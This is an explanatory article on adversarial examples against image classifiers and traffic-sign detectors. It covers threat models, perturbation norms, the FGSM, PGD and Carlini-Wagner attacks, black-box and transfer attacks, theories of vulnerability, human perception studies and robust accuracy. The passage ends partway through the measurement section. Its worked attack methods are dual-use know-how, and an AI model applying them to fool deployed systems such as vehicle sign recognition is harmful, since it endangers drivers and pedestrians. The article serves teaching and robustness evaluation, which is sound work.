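# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers: imperceptible noise, altered road signs, and what to tell users

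## What adversarial examples are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, and the change, called a perturbation, makes it choose the wrong category for a picture that people still recognize correctly. The perturbation may be too small for a person to notice, or it may be visible but seem harmless, like stickers on a stop sign.

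*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, classifies the use of adversarial examples as an evasion attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model during use without changing the model itself. Poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training process, are a separate category.

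### From pixel values to a label

A photograph of a stop sign, cropped and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format, each number ranges from 0 to 255, and software usually divides them all by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a classifier is a function C that takes such a list x and returns one of L labels.

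A neural network carries out this function in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple further step. The weights are internal parameters whose values are set during training. The last layer produces one score per class. If there are only three classes and the scores are 5 for "stop", 2 for "yield" and 1 for "speed limit 25", a standard formula called softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to one, which round to 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The label is the class with the largest number, here "stop".

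The loss measures how bad that answer is, given the true label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. When the probability of "stop" is 0.94, the loss is about 0.07. If altered pixels changed the scores to 2.5, 3.5 and 1, the label would become "yield", the probability of "stop" would fall to about 0.25 and the loss would rise to about 1.4.

The gradient is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes when one number changes slightly. During training, the developer computes the slopes for the weights and uses them to adjust the weights so that the loss goes down. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the slopes for the 3,072 pixel values instead, and uses them to adjust the pixels so that the loss goes up. Both use the same calculus, which is one reason these attacks take little computation.

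### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether a tiny change to a correctly classified picture leaves its label the same, as most people in computer vision assumed. For a given picture and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce that label. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found such a perturbation, and it was hard to see with the naked eye. AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, labelled all the assorted objects in one set of altered pictures "ostrich". The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples".

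They also found that perturbations computed for one network often misled another trained separately, even on different data. In a test on handwritten digits, they computed perturbations on one small network and fed the altered digits to a second, which misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in the second network. Transfer attacks rely on this effect. The attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another.

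A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the picture that most introductions still reprint. They added a faint pattern, computed in a single step (the fast gradient sign method), to a photograph of a panda, and the GoogLeNet classifier changed its label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the new label as "gibbon". The change to each pixel value matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. Goodfellow and his colleagues also rejected the early guess that the networks' extreme complexity was to blame. They argued that the networks behave too much like simple weighted sums, in which thousands of tiny changes in the right directions can add up to a large one.

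Accounts differ on when the field began. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) dates it to the panda example. Vassilev and colleagues go back to theoretical work of 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004, and they credit Biggio and colleagues with an independent discovery in 2013. The longer history seems better, since the spam filters were simple linear models and already had the weakness. The weakness persists, and theorists are still working out how general it is. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title about convolutional networks, a standard design for image classifiers.

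### The threat model

A claim that a classifier is "robust" means little without a threat model, which specifies what the classifier is supposed to be robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper argues that without one, no experiment could fairly prove a robustness claim wrong.

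In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label, which for the stop sign means anything other than "stop". A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular wrong label, such as "speed limit 25". The distinction matters on the road because some mistakes are more dangerous than others.

Knowledge ranges from everything to almost nothing:

| Type of attack | What the attacker has | How the attacker proceeds |
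|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's design and internal parameters | Computes the gradient directly |
| Grey-box | Part of this, such as the design without the parameters | Fills the gaps with estimates |
| Black-box, with queries | Only the model's answers to chosen inputs | Sends many inputs and learns from the answers |
| Black-box, by transfer | Another model for the same task | Attacks that model and reuses the result |

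Some authors treat transfer attacks as a separate category. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, calls them "no-box" because the attacker does not need to query the target.

Carlini and colleagues favour testing against a white-box attacker. Security engineers have long held that a defence should survive even if the enemy knows how it works, and a model that withstands a white-box attacker will withstand a less informed one, while the reverse does not hold. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), who tested cars on the market in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, instead chose transfer as the most realistic assumption, because manufacturers keep their software closed and no general method exists for reconstructing it. Both choices are sound, since white-box testing is meant to find the worst that could happen to the model and transfer testing comes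 closer to what an outsider could do to a product today.

### Permitted changes and the meaning of 8/255

The last part of the threat model, the permitted changes, needs a measure of size. Write x for the original list of pixel values, x′ for the altered list, and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation. A norm is a rule that turns δ into a single number. Two norms recur in work on images:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest change to any single value

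‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest size that the attacker may use: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A common budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) gives as the standard for CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Brightness values from 0 to 255 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so this budget lets each colour channel of each pixel change by at most 8 of the original brightness steps. A red value of 180 may end anywhere from 172 to 188. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, because the altered picture must still be valid and attack software clips values outside that range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. An attack may change all 3,072 values in a picture (32 × 32 pixels, with three colour channels each) at once.

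Two perturbations can be almost the same size in the ℓ₂ norm but very different in the ℓ∞ norm. Shifting every value of the small stop-sign picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ₂ size of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives an ℓ₂ size of √3, or about 1.73, but its ℓ∞ size is about 32 times that of the first perturbation. A budget is therefore meaningless unless its norm is stated, and an ε of 0.5 in one norm cannot be compared directly with an ε of 8/255 in the other.

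Neither norm describes a sticker well. A white sticker on a red sign changes some colour values by far more than 8 steps, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 rules it out. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets are "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. This is a reasonable expert judgement rather than a measurement. Even if it is right, a good score at 8/255 gives no assurance about stickers.

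Researchers have questioned how realistic the attacks in this literature are. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons to offer at least one convincing scenario in which an attacker would follow them. Road signs are the usual example, but Carlini and colleagues remark in a footnote that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Attackers who do have a financial motive can use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The investigators found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of gradient calculations.

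### Classifier, detector and vehicle function

The stop-sign picture above was already cropped. A car's camera captures the whole street, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) points out that a system must find the road sign as well as label it, which is the job of a detector.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, explain how detectors differ from classifiers, using the detector YOLO v2. It divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For every box it outputs a position, a probability that the box contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software then drops boxes with low scores and removes duplicates. A classifier always gives the picture some label, which may be wrong. A detector can also miss a sign that is there or report one that is not.

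Attacking a detector is harder than attacking a classifier. To make a stop sign vanish, the attacker has to keep the score low for every box that might contain it, even as the sign's size and position in the image change with the car's approach. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that altered signs which misled a classifier did not mislead two standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues did mislead both detectors the following year, but the argument that the two tasks differ still holds, and a result for one can't be assumed to hold for the other without a test.

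Traffic sign recognition is a vehicle function that uses a detector to find and identify signs in camera images, then shows the result to the driver or acts on it. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of cameras for this function at 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. The error rate of the whole function is not the same as the detector's, because the function includes more than the model. In the cars they tested, the system commonly kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it, so the driver may still see the correct sign displayed even if the detector misses it in most frames.

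### Deliberate alteration and ordinary damage

Mud, low sun and snow also cause classifiers to misread road signs, but images affected by them are not adversarial examples, because nobody chose those conditions to make the model fail.

For simplicity, assume that the gradient's slope for each of the 3,072 pixel values has a size of 0.02. An attacker who moves each value by 8/255 in its harmful direction raises the loss by roughly 0.02 × 0.031 × 3,072, or about 1.9, enough to change the label in the example above. If each value instead moves up or down by the same amount at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the loss typically shifts by only about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues made the general point that random noise has, on average, no effect on a weighted sum. Szegedy and colleagues had already shown the difference between random and adversarial noise with handwritten digits. The classifier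 still got 51% right under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, while the models under attack got none right under adversarial perturbations with about one-sixteenth of that spread.

Unlike this kind of random noise, snow covers large connected areas and can remove information that any human or machine would need, so the comparison does not show that weather is harmless. It does show why tests under ordinary conditions cannot replace tests against an attacker, who does not sample at random. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a single failure.

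Eykholt and colleagues designed their alterations to road signs to resemble graffiti or tricks of the light, so a driver or road crew may not be able to tell an attack from vandalism by looking. Either way, the right response is often to clean or replace the sign. The difference matters more to people who test the model or estimate how often it will fail.

### Who may need to know

The developer builds and trains the model and can inspect and change its parameters. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, such as a fleet operator or a hospital. It usually cannot alter the model, but it decides where and under what supervision the system runs. The end-user relies on the output, such as a driver who glances at the speed limit on the dashboard or a clinician who reads the label on a scan. Other people, such as passengers, pedestrians and patients, bear some of the risk without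 using the system.

The same party sometimes fills more than one of these roles. A delivery company may pass a carmaker's warning on to its drivers, but the buyer of a private car deals with the manufacturer or dealer and has no fleet manager to do this. Vassilev and colleagues wrote the NIST taxonomy for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. That list does not include drivers or pedestrians, who would have little use for a technical taxonomy.

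Adversarial examples are hard to explain, even to a trained audience. You et al. interviewed three students and three teachers of the subject before building a teaching tool. They point out that the usual demonstration, which shows an original image beside its altered copy, fails when the two look identical. In demonstrations with handwritten digits, however, the changes are easy to see, so a learner may wrongly conclude that a person would spot an attack.

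## Computing a perturbation too small to notice

A white-box attacker has a correctly labelled picture x, its true label y and a budget ε, and wants the perturbation δ within that budget that raises the loss L(x + δ, y) the most. Trial and error will not find it. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture could only go up or down by the full budget, there would be 2³⁰⁷² combinations to try, a number with 925 digits. The gradient makes this search unnecessary because it shows, for every value at once, which direction of change raises the loss.

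### A worked example with a weighted sum

The simplest classifier computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ and outputs "stop" if the score is above zero. Adding δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Each term depends on only one δᵢ, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative weight. Reversing these changes lowers the score as much as possible.

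Suppose the picture has 3,072 values, every weight has a size of 0.01, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. Changing one value by ε shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314, which is negligible. Changing every value by ε, with all the changes pushing the score the same way, shifts it by 3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the average shift is zero and one standard deviation is √3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017. The two perturbations are equally large in the ℓ∞ norm, but the aligned one shifts the score by about 55 times the standard deviation of the random one.

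The aligned perturbation would lower a stop sign's score from 0.5 to about −0.46, and the sign would lose its label. Random noise would almost always leave the score between 0.45 and 0.55. A sign with a score of 20 would keep its label in both cases. The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of values in the image, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number, so the attacker's advantage increases with resolution. For a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the aligned shift is about 518 times the typical random shift.

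Goodfellow and colleagues ran this attack on a real weighted-sum classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier misclassified 99% of the altered digits, compared with 1.6% of the unaltered ones. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A neural network is not a weighted sum. Very close to a given picture, however, its loss behaves almost like one:

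L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The attacker now faces the same problem as before, with g in place of w, and the solution has the same form:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). A value with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, and changing the other values by the same amount doesn't increase it. Under an ℓ₂ limit, every change adds to the norm, and the best single step is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which moves each value in proportion to its slope. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists this variant as the "Fast Gradient L₂" method. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong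 label and steps in the direction that lowers it.

The computation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which they had rescaled, ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

But a one-step attack gains little from a larger budget. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the survey reports error rates of about 63% to 69% for every budget from 2 to 32 brightness levels. The likely reason is that the slopes are accurate only near the starting picture, and a long step in one direction soon leaves that region.

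### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The natural remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and continue. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard attack for testing classifiers. Each round applies the rule

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ) )

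where α is the step size, gᵗ is the gradient at the current picture xᵗ, and Π is the projection, which returns any picture that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it.

In the earlier example, a red value of 180 could range from 172 to 188. PGD starts from a random point in this range, such as 183. With a step size of 2, a positive slope moves the value to 185 and then 187. The next step would take it to 189, so the projection returns it to 188. If the slope has turned negative by then, because the other 3,071 values have moved too, the value drops to 186. FGSM would have moved the value from 180 to either 172 or 188 in one step and stopped. In the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each value to its permitted range and to the usual limits of 0 and 255. In the ℓ₂ norm, it shortens the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it exceeds that length.

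An attacker who only wants a wrong label can stop when the label changes. Someone testing a model usually runs a fixed number of steps, then repeats the attack from other random starting points and keeps the result that is worst for the model. Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps of size 2 for their hardest PGD test on CIFAR-10.

PGD might not work well, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks and an uphill walk may end on a low one. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and running it until the loss stopped rising. The peaks it reached were far apart, in directions almost at right angles to one another, but had nearly the same height. The paper therefore conjectures that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though it concedes that isolated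 higher peaks could exist where such methods rarely find them. Restarts did strengthen the attack slightly. On a handwritten-digit model trained to resist attack, accuracy under a 100-step attack was 91.8% with one start and 89.3% with twenty. Testers now often run several different attacks together, as in the AutoAttack suite.

### The smallest change that works: Carlini and Wagner

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and maximise the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label t:

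minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

For the ℓ₂ version of the attack they squared the norm. The function f measures how far the network still is from the wrong answer:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z is the network's scores before softmax. The earlier stop sign has scores of 5 for "stop", 2 for "yield" and 1 for "speed limit 25", so if the target is "yield", f starts at 5 − 2 = 3. With κ = 0, f reaches zero once "yield" overtakes every other class, and the attack then only shrinks δ. With κ = 2, the attack continues until "yield" leads by 2 points, which makes the mistake more confident but requires a larger perturbation.

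The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the optimiser leaves the image unchanged, and if it is too large, the optimiser reaches the wrong label with little regard to the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner found the smallest workable c by binary search. In their comparison of methods, they used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, compared with a single step for FGSM. To keep pixel values valid, they wrote each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised v without constraints. Their perturbations were so small that rounding to whole brightness levels could undo the misclassification, so they ran a further search after rounding to restore it when needed.

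Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the best gave perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, which was the ordinary training loss that earlier attacks had used. A defence may therefore appear to work only because the attack used to test it optimised a poor objective. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect classifiers, had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded against it every time.

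These methods also apply in principle to vision-language models, which take a picture along with text and reply in words, because the output doesn't have to be a label from a fixed list. Any reply an attacker might want has a loss, and that loss has a gradient with respect to the pixels. How large a perturbation the methods need against a particular model has to be found by experiment.

### Attacks without the model's parameters

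An attacker who can't see the model's parameters can't compute the gradient directly, but can estimate it from the model's outputs. The attacker records the loss with one pixel value raised slightly and again with it lowered slightly, then divides the difference in loss by the difference in pixel value. Each slope takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 6,144 queries for a 32-by-32 colour picture and more than half a million for a 299-by-299 photograph. In practice, attackers therefore change many values at once in random patterns and accept a rough estimate. If the model returns only a label, without probabilities, the attacker can start with a picture that the model already labels wrongly and move it gradually towards the original, checking at each step that the label is still wrong.

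The operator of a service can log its inputs and notice the thousands of nearly identical pictures sent in a query attack, or limit how many pictures each user may send. A transfer attack avoids this because the attacker computes the perturbation on their own model. That model may be one trained for the same task, or a substitute trained to copy the target's answers. Carlini and Wagner note that earlier researchers had already trained such substitutes.

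Transfer is less reliable than direct attack, but attackers can make it more likely to succeed by optimising the perturbation against several models together. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which a perturbation that misled five models was more likely to mislead a sixth. Attackers can also raise κ to require a more confident misclassification, as Carlini and Wagner did to carry their attack from an undefended network to a distilled one.

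How well a perturbation transfers depends heavily on the model it comes from. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on adversarial examples, with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Model used to compute the perturbation | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
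| PGD, 30 steps, with the Carlini-Wagner loss | The target itself | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy of the target | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The same design, trained only on unaltered pictures | 86.0% |

A tester who used only FGSM would have overstated this network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points, and one who used only attacks transferred from an ordinarily trained network would have concluded that attacks hardly affect it.

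### Why classifiers yield

The linear explanation, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed along with FGSM, is the oldest of the main ones. Developers build networks largely from parts that respond linearly, because such networks are easier to train, so the arithmetic of the weighted sum applies to them. The success of FGSM, a crude one-step attack, is evidence for this explanation. A comparison with a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response fades as an input moves away from the patterns it has learned, also supports it. FGSM made it misclassify 55.4% of handwritten digits, but the network's average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

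The linear account may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If different networks all resemble the weighted sum that best fits the same data, they should be vulnerable in the same directions and make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial digits on a deep network and tested them on two simpler classifiers, a weighted sum and an RBF network. When the deep network and the simpler classifier were both wrong, the weighted sum chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

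*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted", but later measurements counted against its strict form. Many networks consist of straight-line pieces joined at bends, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located these pieces exactly. It found that a picture and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption.

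That conclusion seems too strong. A line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight, and Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's score rose almost linearly as an image changed from the original to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. However, Mądry and colleagues also found adversarial perturbations that pointed somewhat against the gradient at the original image, which a linear approximation there would not predict. Local linearity is therefore a better explanation of why attacks take little computation than of why they are possible.

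Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead argued, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that pictures contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people do not use. Training rewards a classifier for using anything predictive, so it learns these patterns along with ears and tails. An attacker can then alter the faint patterns without changing anything a person relies on.

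Their definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is a function that turns a picture into a number. It is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, which means that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted δ for each picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

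A useful, non-robust feature passes the ordinary test and fails this one.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training picture in CIFAR-10 a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign it to a chosen wrong class, then changed the label to match. A picture that any person would still see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. Guessing among the ten classes would score about 10%, which suggests that the perturbations contained features useful for classifying ordinary photographs and were not just quirks of the first network.

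In a harder version, Ilyas and colleagues gave every class one fixed wrong label, so that all dogs might be labeled as cats. A network that learned from the visible content of these training pictures would do badly on the real test, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. This result is stronger than the one from the random version, because there, as they acknowledge, a little visible information about the new class may leak into the perturbation and help the network.

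In the reverse experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with some resistance. Transfer fits this account too. Among five network designs, those that learned best from the relabelled pictures were also misled most often by transferred perturbations.

Not every attack exploits useful non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, citing adversarial examples that another researcher built to avoid such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights.

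Other critics accept the experiment but dispute its interpretation. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones and so may be less alien to people than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the ordinary sense, because if they were, a model would be expected to learn good general representations from them alone. These objections narrow the claim but do not overturn the central finding that perturbations can carry enough information about a class to teach it to a new network.

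The geometric explanation does not depend on training or data. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of the points in any region lie close to its boundary, so most pictures in a class should have a picture of another class nearby. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a version of this for every possible classifier. They treat each possible picture as a point and connect two points if the pictures differ in exactly one value. Any set that contains no more than half of the points grows rapidly when neighbours are repeatedly added to it. If most pictures in a class of that size were far from its boundary, adding their neighbours in this way would produce a set that was still inside the class but larger than it, which is impossible.

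The theorem applies to pictures of n by n pixels with h colour channels. For any c > 0 and any class that covers no more than half of all possible pictures, less than a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of the pictures in the class keep their label under every possible change to up to 2 + c√h · n values. With n = 32, h = 3 and c = 1.5, changing about 85 of the 3,072 values is enough to alter the label of about 98% of the pictures in the class. At 224 by 224 pixels, the number rises to about 584 out of 150,528, so the share of values that must change falls from 2.8% to 0.4%.

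The proof holds for any classifier, but it explains less about real attacks than it seems to. It covers all possible pictures, almost all of which look like television static. Photographs are such a tiny fraction of the total that they could all belong to the robust minority. The changes it guarantees are also larger than attackers need. For the small pictures, a related bound in the same paper guarantees that a perturbation with an ℓ₂ length of at most about 3.4 can change the label of about 98% of the pictures in a class. That is roughly twice the length of the largest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows. Networks of the same design, used on pictures of the same size, also differ greatly in how well they resist attack depending on their training data, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

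Dai and Gifford point out that their theorem must also apply to people. They imagine a person in a room who labels every picture that appears on a screen. That person is a classifier, so some changes that are small by the theorem's measure must alter the person's answer. But those changes may be plainly visible, like a few pen strokes that turn one word into another.

The feature-based account has the best experimental support and is compatible with the other two. A network that relies on faint predictive patterns can respond to them almost linearly, and geometry limits how robust any replacement network could be.

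### Whether people notice, and whether it affects them

Some adversarial examples are imperceptible, though they don't have to be. Carlini and Wagner could make a standard ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see. Attacks commonly allow larger changes, and finding out whether people notice those requires experiments with people.

Elsayed and colleagues asked whether perturbations computed to fool machines would also mislead people who saw a picture only briefly. They optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once, after giving each network an extra first layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. Thirty-eight people sat 61 centimetres from a screen. A picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns to cut off further visual processing, and the viewer pressed one of two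 buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, which is four times the usual limit of 8 and large enough to see.

A perturbation of that size might cause mistakes just by degrading the picture. As a control, viewers also saw pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its size and general texture but breaks its match with the picture beneath. In another condition, neither answer was correct. Viewers might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog", so any consistent preference would have to come from the perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the perturbations influenced people's choices.

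Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment of the same design, also with 38 viewers. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the inverted one (95% confidence interval). They explain that this is weak evidence on its own because the perturbation may have hidden details that people needed, and because viewers who had unlimited time to look at cats and dogs still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls.

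Their later experiments removed both the time limit and the large budgets. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, with perturbations of between 2 and 16 brightness steps. They had to choose the version that looked more like a given class:

- In one experiment, with 389 people, the class was the true one. One version had a perturbation that made networks more confident of it, and the other had one that made them less confident.
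- In another, with 396 people, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards the given class, and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right.
- In the last, again with 389 people, the two perturbations pointed to two different wrong classes, such as "sheep" and "chair".

Both versions showed the same scene, so its visible content could not explain a preference for either one. People chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and by 5 to 7 points in the other two. The bias grew with the perturbation budget.

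This is good evidence that people are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns as networks, but the effect is slight. Someone who picks the "right" version about 55 times in 100, when guessing would give 50, has not mistaken a sheep for a chair, while a network given the same picture often changes its answer completely. Participants had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, and the results do not show that a driver or a radiologist would misread an altered image or notice the alteration.

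Studies of more conspicuous images have reached different conclusions about how much people and machines have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could anticipate the labels that machines gave to patterns of static, altered digits and other odd pictures. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* repeated such comparisons with tighter controls on which images and answer choices were used, and agreement fell almost to chance. Much of the earlier agreement seems to have come from people using cues such as colour to make educated guesses among a few labels. Veerabadran and colleagues' pairs of photographs are less open to this criticism because both show the same scene, but their participants also had to answer a question they would never face in ordinary life.

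The norms that define the budget are a poor guide to whether people will notice a perturbation. Sharif and colleagues argued in 2018 that closeness in such a norm is not the same as visual similarity. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values, some of them by a lot, but nobody would notice. Altering a few pixels in the middle of a plain sky leaves an obvious blemish even though the ℓ₂ distance is small.

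Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, found a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 that differ in only 63 of their 784 pixels. A digit could be closer to one from a different class than to a noisy copy of itself, whether distance was measured by the number of changed pixels, the sum of the changes or the ℓ₂ norm. He therefore preferred to bound the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel and so prevents an attacker from completely rewriting a few of them.

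An ℓ₁ budget limits the sum of all the changes to an image's pixel values, regardless of sign, so the same budget allows a few large changes or many small ones. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) added a cap on the change to any one value and let the attacks adapt. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the largest single change typically fell by 80%. In one ImageNet test, a cap of 4/255 reduced the success rate only from 89% to 85%.

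Two perturbations with the same ℓ₁ size can therefore be equally effective but look quite different. In some of the ImageNet tests, the capped versions also scored better on LPIPS and DISTS, which use neural networks to estimate how different two images look. Shirian and colleagues caution that a better score does not prove that people would miss the change.

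## Measuring robust accuracy and reading the score

To measure clean accuracy, a tester shows the classifier each test picture once and counts the correct labels. Robust accuracy also depends on every altered version of each picture that the threat model allows. For N test pictures xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, it is

robust accuracy = (number of pictures for which C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every permitted δ) / N

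The threat model permits δ if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of xᵢ + δ stays between 0 and 1. An image counts as a failure if the classifier gets any permitted version of it wrong. The unaltered image (δ = 0) is one of those versions, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

There are too many permitted perturbations to try them all, so in practice testers can only find upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

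### What an attack shows and what a proof shows

An attack searches for a perturbation δ that changes the classifier's label for a picture. Finding one shows that the classifier isn't robust on that picture, but finding none doesn't prove that it is, because the search may have missed a δ that works. The share of pictures still classified correctly after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

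A proof works from the other side. A verification method calculates how far any permitted δ could move the classifier's scores, and the picture passes if the true class stays ahead even in the worst case. These calculations err on the side of caution, so they may fail to prove a picture that is in fact robust. Together, the two methods give

share of pictures proved robust ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share of pictures that survive the attack

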